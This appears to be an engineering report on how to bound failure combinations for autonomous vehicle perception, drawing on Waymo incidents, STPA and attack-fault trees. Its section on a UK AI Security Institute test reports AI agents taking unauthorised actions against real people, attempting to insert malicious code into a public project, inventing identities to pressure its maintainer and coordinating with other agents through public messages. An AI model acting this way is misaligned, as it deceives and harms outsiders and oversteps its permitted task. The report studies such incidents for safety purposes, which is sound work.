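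According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the state's utilities commission, the first signals went dark at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they were classed as needing outside help. Not all of these stops were at dark signals.

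A shared pool of helpers can become overloaded suddenly. Suppose the helpers can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 15 from cars. If requests rise to 25 a minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait seven and a half minutes.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFCTA also reports that more than 1,500 taxis stalled, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area.

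The combination was therefore many dark signals, heavy congestion and a limited number of helpers. Waymo had considered dark signals and had experience with small outages. Its accounts don't show that it had planned for so many cars requesting help at once, and it called the circumstances "a novel challenge" in its filing. In Paté-Cornell's terms this was a perfect storm, since every factor was known. Perrow's idea of coupling also fits, because cars in different parts of the city delayed each other by joining the same queue. Testing one car at one dark signal could not have revealed the problem.

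### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble with freeway roadworks had a much longer history. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists six events in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The report attributes these events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

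The priority problem is close to what Leveson describes. Avoiding a hazard in one lane and staying out of a closed lane are both sensible, but the software had to choose between them and chose badly, which could happen without any sensor or computer breaking.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. The last three came after another software update, on 6 November, meant to keep cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents.

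California barred Waymo's cars from its freeways on 11 November. The state's motor vehicle department said that a car had entered a closure near Burlingame and that such incursions kept happening despite corrective measures, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. This combination had been on Waymo's list for seven months, so the problem was an unfixed hazard rather than a gap in the list.

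The department also cited a car that tried to pass police running a traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles, but only "when the AV detects that it may be in a construction zone". Police can run a traffic break where there are no roadworks, and the June report does not show whether Waymo had considered that case.

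### An AI test that reached real people

The July 2026 incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) involved a risk that the testers had accepted. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven AI models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

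Several conditions coincided:

- The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.
- The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed.
- Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet.
- The institute had no monitor designed to watch the runs as they happened.

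Agents also acted this way in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake in the instructions does not fully explain the behaviour. The institute had judged the danger of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". An entry on a list of combinations can therefore go out of date even if nothing in the test environment changes. When developers replace a learned component with a more capable one, engineers need to review the combinations they previously dismissed.

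The runs were also not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. The rate of ten runs in 122, about 8 per cent, is therefore a poor estimate of how often a single isolated agent would misbehave.

### Looking for unsafe control actions

Leveson's alternative to starting from faults is *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA. It treats safety as a problem of control. Leveson and John Thomas set out four steps in their *STPA Handbook* (2018):

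1. Analysts state the losses they want to prevent, such as a death, and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what gives commands to what, and what feedback comes back.
3. For every command, they work out when it would be unsafe.
4. They look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe command, or to a safe command that has no effect.

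The handbook gives four ways in which a command can be unsafe. Here they are for the delivery vehicle's command to brake:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The program does not give it | A child is in the path and the vehicle keeps going |
| The program gives it when it causes a hazard | The vehicle brakes hard on ice and slides into a cyclist |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Braking starts when the child is already too close |
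| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The vehicle stays stopped across the exit of a fire station |

In the fourth step, analysts might ask why the program would fail to brake for a child. Its information about the road might be wrong because the pedestrian detector left the child out of its list, the list arrived late, or the camera froze. Only the last of these has to involve a broken part. A requirement that the program never rely on an old list would cover every possible cause of an old list, just as the earlier requirements cover every cause of false sensor readings.

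Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, report in their handbook that it found all the scenarios that fault trees and other older methods did, plus many more, often involving software or no failure at all. Independent comparisons deserve more weight. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA Safety Analysis Methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to a car's collision avoidance system. Each method found hazards that the other missed, with STPA finding more software errors and FMEA more component failures. This was a single case study, and counting hazards does not show how dangerous they are, but the result is a good reason to use both methods.

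STPA can be exhaustive only for the diagram analysts draw. A diagram of one taxi and one remote helper would prompt them to ask what happens if the helper answers too late, but it would not show hundreds of other taxis waiting for the same helper. STPA also assigns no probabilities, so engineers still need a cut-off rule to decide which scenarios the design must withstand.

### Margins and design extension conditions

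Engineers can protect a system against some unlisted events by making it stronger than the listed events require. Basic and Vrbanic note that the IAEA asks for conservative margins or other precautions against unanticipated failures in nuclear equipment that staff can't test as fully as they would like.

A margin works best if performance worsens gradually. Suppose the delivery vehicle must work when fog limits visibility to 50 metres, and its engineers also test it at 40. If the detector does only slightly worse at 40 metres, it has some protection against fog that is thicker than expected. If it starts missing most pedestrians at 45, it has what nuclear engineers call a *cliff edge*. Fukushima had one at ground level, because a wave slightly higher than the ground could flood equipment throughout the site. A margin also protects only against more of the same condition, so extra tolerance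 for fog may not help with ice on the lidar.

Nuclear regulators go further by naming *design extension conditions*, accidents that are more severe than the design basis or involve additional failures. The IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants: Design* (2016) requires designers to choose them using engineering judgement and both deterministic and probabilistic analysis. Typical examples are a long loss of all alternating-current power and a melted core. Designers may analyse these conditions with realistic assumptions, just as the NRC allows for shared software failures.

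These conditions are still a list, though a longer one. But the equipment a plant adds for them can also help in events that are not on the list. US plants now keep portable pumps and generators that staff can use no matter what disabled the permanent ones. This works only if the event leaves the portable equipment intact and staff can reach and connect it in time. At Fukushima, one generator at Unit 6 survived and supplied the power to cool Units 5 and 6. It was air-cooled, so it needed no seawater, and the flood did not reach its switchgear.

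### Restricting operation and falling back

An operator can also avoid a dangerous combination without understanding it, by keeping the system out of the conditions where it occurs. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps after problems on flooded roads, while it worked on a permanent remedy. It has also taken its driverless cars off freeways until it has a remedy for closed lanes.

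Such a limit requires the system to detect that it is approaching the boundary and to have somewhere to go. That is easy for a freeway on a map, but a power cut can start with hundreds of cars already inside the affected area. Waymo started recalling cars to its depots at about 3 pm that day because its own facilities had lost power.

Authorities can also impose limits from outside. New California rules let emergency officials order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The order may not reach the cars in a disaster that also disables the communications network.

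For anything that gets past these limits, Kang proposes a monitor that compares what is happening with the deviations engineers have listed. If it finds a match, it starts the response designed for that deviation. If it detects an unlisted deviation, it triggers a general fail-safe, such as an orderly shutdown. The monitor has to detect that something is wrong, which is difficult when an input is false but plausible.

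A fallback must also keep working during the fault that makes it necessary. Waymo's helpers were the fallback when its cars could not determine what to do, but the power cut that caused this uncertainty also overloaded the helpers. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the backlog, so it is unclear whether lost connections contributed. Either way, engineers should test a fallback under the conditions that would cause many vehicles to need it at once.

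Stopping is a common choice of safe state, but it is not always safe. Hundreds of delivery vehicles stopped at intersections can block ambulances, even though one stopped on a quiet street is only a nuisance. A requirement to "stop when uncertain" should therefore state where a vehicle may stop, for how long, and how many vehicles may stop at once. It should also require the vehicle to be able to clear the road without remote help.

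### Adding new combinations after incidents

Developers can extend a list by adding combinations they discover during use. After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need less help. The UK institute is adding real-time monitoring, tighter network controls and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

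The record of incidents can also give a rough estimate of how much is still missing. Under a formula that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, crediting the idea to Alan Turing, the probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is approximately:

P(new kind) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (total number of incidents)

Suppose the delivery company has recorded 400 incidents, and 20 combinations have each occurred only once. About 20/400, or 5 per cent, of further incidents should involve a combination it has never seen. This estimate assumes that conditions stay the same, so it does not hold if the company moves to a new city, updates the detector or attracts an attacker. It also does not measure how serious the new combinations will be, and it depends on how finely the company classifies incidents.

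Adding a combination to the list helps only if the fix works. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a September 2025 incident, found through field monitoring, in which a Waymo car slowed for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo changed the software, but Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

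If cars used to enter a closed lane in one of every 1,000 encounters with roadworks, confirming a fix at 95 per cent confidence would take about 3,000 independent encounters in which no car enters a closed lane. Engineers can produce many of these encounters quickly with staged closures and simulation, but they have to vary the cones, signs and surrounding traffic, or they will confirm only that the cars can handle the closures already on record.

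## How can the three approaches set the boundary for one learned component?

Reliability engineers, adversarial-robustness researchers and red teams have different grounds for leaving a combination out, and they tend to overlook different things.

| | Reliability engineering | Adversarial threat model | Red-team scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the combination | Wear, accidents, weather, design mistakes | An attacker with stated goals, knowledge and access | Testers who imitate attackers or careless users |
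| How specialists exclude one | They calculate that it is rare enough for the harm it would do | They show that the attacker lacks the access or means | They leave it out of the plan, or run out of time |
| Evidence they accept | Failure rates, fault trees, arguments for independence | The strongest attack found within the allowed set, or a proof | Successful attacks, with a record of attempts and conditions |
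| What they typically miss | Deliberate acts, unnoticed shared causes, errors with no broken part | Ordinary faults, and anything outside the allowed set | Rare faults, and attacks that did not occur to the team |

Two unrelated sensor faults may occur together too rarely to matter in a reliability analysis, but a vandal could imitate both in a minute. A company can therefore keep every combination in the requirement unless both the failure rates and the threat model justify dropping it. Red-team scope may exclude a combination from testing for lack of time, but that doesn't justify dropping it from the requirement, because the vehicle may still encounter it on the street.

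### Working out the rates

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. The delivery vehicle's pedestrian detector uses one camera and one lidar, and this version of the vehicle has no on-board check of the lidar's alignment. Its engineers are concerned about two faults:

- *Camera blur* arises once in 10,000 hours, for instance when a lens works loose. A sharpness check reports it, and staff fix it within an hour.
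- *Lidar shift*, in which the lidar turns on its mounting, arises once in 100,000 hours. Staff check the alignment every 100 hours.

A shift that begins at a random moment lasts 50 hours on average before the next check, so the lidar is out of line for this share of the time:

10⁻⁵ × 100 / 2 = 0.0005, or 0.05 per cent

The company's cut-off is once in 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour). A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 3,000 hours a year would encounter a combination at the cut-off about once every three years. Excluding a combination means assuming that the detector always fails when it occurs. At BMW, Werling and colleagues apply a similar test to short-lived hazards. They set the probability of the dangerous behaviour to 1 and accept the resulting risk only if it is a small fraction of the risk allowed for the whole system.

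| Combination | Calculation | Rate per hour | Compared with the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur begins while the lidar happens to be shifted | 10⁻⁴ × 0.0005 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Half: leave out |
| One knock causes blur and shift (5% of blur events) | 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 times: include |
| Blur begins in low sun (5% of driving time) | 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 50 times: include |
| One knock causes blur and shift in low sun | 5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.05 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 times: include |

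The last row stays in with three conditions, even though the first drops out with two. Once a knock has affected both sensors, any further condition present more than 2 per cent of the time, as rain and darkness would be in most towns, takes the set over the cut-off.

The 5 per cent share becomes 50 per cent when measured against lidar shifts, because knocks cause 5 of the 10 lidar shifts in every million hours and those 5 come with blur. An engineer who quotes a beta factor for this pair therefore has to say which sensor's failures it refers to.

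Multiplying the rate of blur by 5 per cent to account for low sun works because staff fix blur within an hour. The same calculation would be wrong for lidar shift, which lasts long enough to coincide with low sun almost every time. Lidar shift and low sun therefore occur together nearly as often as the shift itself, at about 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100 times the cut-off.

The detector receives much the same data whether a knock or two separate faults caused the blur and the shift. The exclusion in the first row therefore helps only if separate faults can produce data that a knock can't. Suppose tests on real housings show that a knock never turns the lidar by more than 3°, while a loose mounting can turn it further. Blur with a shift of more than 3° then occurs at most 5 times in 100 million hours, so the engineers can leave it out as an accident.

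They also need a limit on the total rate of all the combinations they exclude. If each pair occurs at this rate, a limit of one in a million hours would let them exclude only twenty of the 190 pairs that the vehicle's twenty faults can form.

### Adding an attacker

The company's threat model describes an attacker who can touch the outside of a parked vehicle for five minutes but can't reach its software or training data. This attacker can smear grease on the lens and twist the lidar by 10°. The failure rates above don't measure how often attackers do this, so they can't justify excluding the combination.

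Few studies have examined attacks on several sensors at once. *SoK* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, sorts the attacks into 20 methods and calls the research fragmented and imbalanced. It also proposes an attack that combines an infrared laser with false lidar signals. The attack defeated the sensor fusion in a digital simulation, which is weaker evidence than a road test.

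An *attack-fault tree* puts accidents and attacks in one diagram. It works like a fault tree, except that some of the bottom events are steps an attacker takes. Here is one for the delivery vehicle, on the assumption that the detector omits people when both sensors are degraded:

- The detector omits a person (AND gate)
  - The camera image is degraded (OR gate)
    - B: dirt or wear blurs it
    - G: an attacker greases the lens
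    - K: a knock moves both sensors
  - The lidar is out of line (OR gate)
    - S: its mounting works loose
    - T: an attacker twists it
    - K: a knock moves both sensors

The minimal cut sets are {K}, {B, S}, {G, T}, {B, T} and {G, S}. A safety team that lists only accidents will find {K} and {B, S}, and a security team that lists only attacks will find {G, T}. Both will miss {B, T} and {G, S}, which combine an attack with a fault.

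Soltani, Diale and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Security Risk Mitigation in Satellite Missions via Attack-Fault-Defense Trees*, applied a version of this method to the ground systems for a satellite project at Ascentio Technologies, an Argentine company. Their tree, which also includes defences, produced 22 combinations. Six had no defence in the tree, and a single defence covered ten others, all pairs of attack steps.

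One of the 22 sets mixed attack steps with a fault, requiring a username, a password and an event labelled HE, apparently human error. The results also list HE as sufficient by itself, so the larger set isn't minimal unless the label covers two different events. The analysis needed no probabilities, so a company can use it before it has any failure data, but it can't rank the combinations by likelihood.

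### An attacker who waits

The order of events matters when an attacker can see a fault. *Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) gives failures a probability and attack steps a cost, then finds the attacker's best choices. In a small example, a system stops if either of its two parts is disabled. Disabling a part requires both a fault, with a probability of 0.5, and an attack that costs 10.

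| What the attacker does | Highest cost | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks one part without looking | 10 | 50% |
| Attacks both parts without looking | 20 | 75% |
| Looks for a fault, then attacks a faulty part | 10 | 75% |

An attacker who looks first halves the maximum cost of getting a 75 per cent chance. The average cost is only 7.5, because the attacker spends nothing when neither part has a fault.

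The saving could be far greater for the delivery fleet. An attacker who greases the lens of a random vehicle has a 1 in 2,000 chance of picking one with a shifted lidar. But with 1,000 vehicles on the road, at least one has a shifted lidar about 39 per cent of the time. If its behaviour reveals the fault, perhaps because it brakes for objects beside the road, the attacker can wait for that vehicle. The threat model should therefore state which faults an outsider could notice. The attacker may not need to wait, since kicking the housing could cause the shift.

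Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg also analysed an oil pipeline with 2³¹ possible attack strategies. Only four gave the best chance of success for the time they took. One took 541 units of time and had a 5.4 per cent chance of causing a leak, while another took 546 and was certain to cause one. An owner who assumed that attackers would stop at 541 would judge the risk modest, although an attacker with 1 per cent more time would always succeed. The calculation treats accidental failures as independent, so engineers would have to add shared causes, such as knocks, to the tree themselves.

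### From combinations to a requirement

*Safety Interfaces for Component-Based Systems*, by Elmqvist, Nadjm-Tehrani and Minea, suggests a useful format. A supplier delivers each component with a *safety interface*, which lists the single and double faults the component can tolerate and what each case requires of the rest of the system. In the paper's example, a component is safe if at least one of its two inputs is 1. It can tolerate a fault in either input if the other is certain to be 1, but it can't tolerate faults in both. The detector has the same problem when neither sensor shows the person.

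Elmqvist and colleagues derive these statements with software that checks a formal model of the component. Nobody has a comparable model of what a pedestrian looks like, so the detector's interface would have to come from tests.

The wording has to define who counts as a person. In their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025) say that nobody can fully specify the concept "pedestrian". In one experiment they cite, people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average only 81 per cent of their labels matched. Shahbeigi and Hawkins recommend specifying what can be specified and monitoring the component in use to cover the rest.

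The component also needs performance targets, such as those for the pedestrian detector in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. That detector may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and must locate those within 80 metres to within 50 centimetres. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, it may miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image. The two limits on misses fit together poorly, because a detector that only just met the first would exceed the 1 per cent of sequences in which the second allows more misses. If it missed 7 per cent of pedestrians independently in each image, about 4 per cent of sequences would contain two or more misses. If each miss lasted for the whole sequence, 7 per cent would.

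SMIRK's operating domain also assumes overhead sun and clean sensors, and its developers gave security a low priority because their safety standard didn't cover it. An analysis with these limits would have missed all of the delivery vehicle's failure combinations. But SMIRK also requires data that reflect the effects of known system failures, and the delivery company should copy that requirement.

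Burton gives a sample requirement that covers any sequence of a set number of images and asks for enough accuracy to avoid a collision. Following that idea, the delivery company can count encounters with people instead of images. The permitted number of misses follows from the cut-off. An excluded combination that lasts an hour may put the vehicle at risk for 10⁻⁷ of its driving time. For an included combination to leave no more risk than that, the permitted miss rate is:

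10⁻⁷ / (share of driving time spent in the combination)

Blur in low sun occurs 5 × 10⁻⁶ of the time, so the detector may miss one person in 50 under those conditions. Lidar shift in low sun occurs 0.0005 × 0.05, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, of the time, so the detector may miss one in 250. The requirement below halves both allowed miss rates as a margin.

### The written requirement

The requirement applies to anyone in the vehicle's path or about to enter it, including children, wheelchair users and people lying on the ground.

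*Required behaviour.* "In time" means within 1.5 seconds of the person coming into view at 12 metres. The detector must locate the person to within 50 centimetres.

| Condition, whatever its cause | The detector must | It may fall short in |
|---|---|---|
| Blur in low sun | List the person in time | 1 encounter in 100 |
| Lidar shift up to 3° in low sun | List the person in time | 1 encounter in 500 |
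| Blur with lidar shift up to 3° | List the person in time | 1 encounter in 100 |
| The same in low sun, rain or darkness | List the person or order a stop in time | 1 encounter in 100 |
| Lidar shift over 3°, with or without blur | Order a stop in time | 1 encounter in 100 |

The words "whatever its cause" mean that the same rows cover grease and a loose lens. Since an attacker can choose where to put the grease, each limit applies to the worst pattern that testers find, not the average. Staff must also check the lidar whenever they fix a blurred camera, because a knocked lidar could otherwise stay misaligned for up to 100 hours after the blur is gone.

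*Exclusions.* Each one has a named owner and a date by which that person must review it.

| What the requirement leaves out | Reason | What the reason depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding people despite blur and a lidar shift over 3° | As an accident, it arises at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour; if an attacker causes it, the vehicle must stop | Knocks never turn the lidar by more than 3° |
| A third fault, present less than 2% of the time, after a knock | It arises less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour | The knock does not cause the third fault, and no outsider can see or cause it |
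| An attacker who fully controls the data from both sensors | No detector could give a correct answer | Seals on the sensor cables, which the security team inspects |
| Tampering with software or training data | The attacker in the threat model has no access to them | The security team's separate requirement for suppliers |

*Evidence.* The company must keep the following:

- Engineers strike sensor housings in different places and record how often the camera blurs, how often the lidar moves and how far.
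- Testers stage 300 independent encounters for each limit of 1 in 100, and 1,500 for the limit of 1 in 500. If the detector never falls short, they can be 95 per cent confident that it meets the limit.
- A program searches for the worst smear in each row, and the testers use that smear in the staged encounters.
- A red team gets the attacker's five minutes of access. Some of its vehicles already have a shifted lidar, and the team knows which ones, because a patient attacker might know too.
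- Maintenance staff record every blurred camera and shifted lidar, and whether they found the two together.

Counting images instead would take much more data. Pai calculated that testing the airport sign detector would require 26,393 independent images to be 99.9 per cent certain that the measured miss rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the true one. Successive images of one person are not independent, so each encounter might supply only one independent image.

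### When to reopen the decision

Events that should reopen the decision at once include a new version of the detector, a change to the sensor mountings, a move to another town, a missed lidar check, any sign of tampering and a newly published attack on similar sensors.

The fleet's records should also trigger reviews. In 3 million hours a year, the company expects about 300 cases of blur, including 15 in which the same knock also shifts the lidar, so one year's records would give a fair test of the 5 per cent figure.

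Exclusions are harder to check. Blur with a separate shift of more than 3° should occur at most 0.15 times a year. One case would occur by chance in about one year in seven, so it should prompt a review but isn't enough to show that the exclusion is wrong. Two cases in the same year would occur by chance only about once a century, so the company should then withdraw the exclusion until it can explain them.

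BMW's procedure shows that a company can respond quickly. Werling and colleagues describe a team that works around the clock to analyse every case in which a car in the fleet resorts to its emergency manoeuvre. If cases cluster on a stretch of road, predefined criteria determine when the system must shut down there.

Software can do part of this work for attacks. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that assembles attack-fault trees from the experts' fault trees, a description of the system's parts and public databases of software flaws. The tool can rebuild the tree while the system is running, and the researchers demonstrated it on the controls of a drone. It takes each attack's probability from a public score that estimates how likely anyone is to exploit a flaw within a year of its disclosure.

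That score gives attacks a number that can be used in a fault tree, but it describes attackers in general. Pekaric and colleagues left out profiles of particular attackers, partly because experts have to write them by hand and could get them wrong. The score also covers only published software flaws, so the delivery company would still have to judge how likely somebody is to grease a lens.

### Which assumptions change the answer most

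The table shows how far each assumption would have to move, with the others unchanged, before a decision about accidental combinations changed.

| Assumption | Value used | Value at which a decision changes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of blur events in which a knock also shifts the lidar | 5% | 0.05% | Blur with a small shift could drop out |
| Share of driving time in low sun | 5% | 0.1% | Blur in low sun could drop out |
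| Rate of camera blur | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 5,000 hours | Blur with a large shift comes in |
| Time between lidar checks | 100 hours | 200 hours | Blur with a large shift comes in |
| Time before staff fix blur | 1 hour | 50 hours | Blur with a large shift comes in |

The two main inclusions would hold despite large errors, but doubling the blur rate would overturn the exclusion of blur with a large shift. That exclusion also depends on multiplying a hidden fault's rate by half the time between checks. The FAA uses the whole time, which would put this combination exactly at the cut-off.

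The assumption about knocks has the largest effect. With no shared cause, blur and shift would coincide 5 times in 100 million hours. If 5 per cent of blur cases come from a knock that also shifts the lidar, they coincide about 100 times as often. Ordinary driving is unlikely to justify the lower figure, because the company would need about 6,000 cases of blur without a knocked lidar to be 95 per cent confident that the share is below 0.05 per cent, and the fleet would take 20 years to collect them. Until the company has better evidence, it should keep the combination among those the component must handle.

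An analysis like this can also show where to change the design. In an example by Werling and colleagues, the estimated rate of serious injuries from one traffic scenario was about seven times the limit for the whole system. Their sensitivity analysis traced most of the risk to the car's speed and suggested that more accurate braking would hardly help. They therefore limited how much faster the car could drive than the traffic in the next lane.

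More frequent lidar checks would not reduce how often a knock disturbs both of the delivery vehicle's sensors, but mounting the sensors separately might. If separate mountings cut the share of blur events that also shift the lidar from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the two faults would coincide 1.5 times in 10 million hours, which is still slightly above the cut-off. An attacker with five minutes beside the vehicle could reach both mountings even if they were separate.
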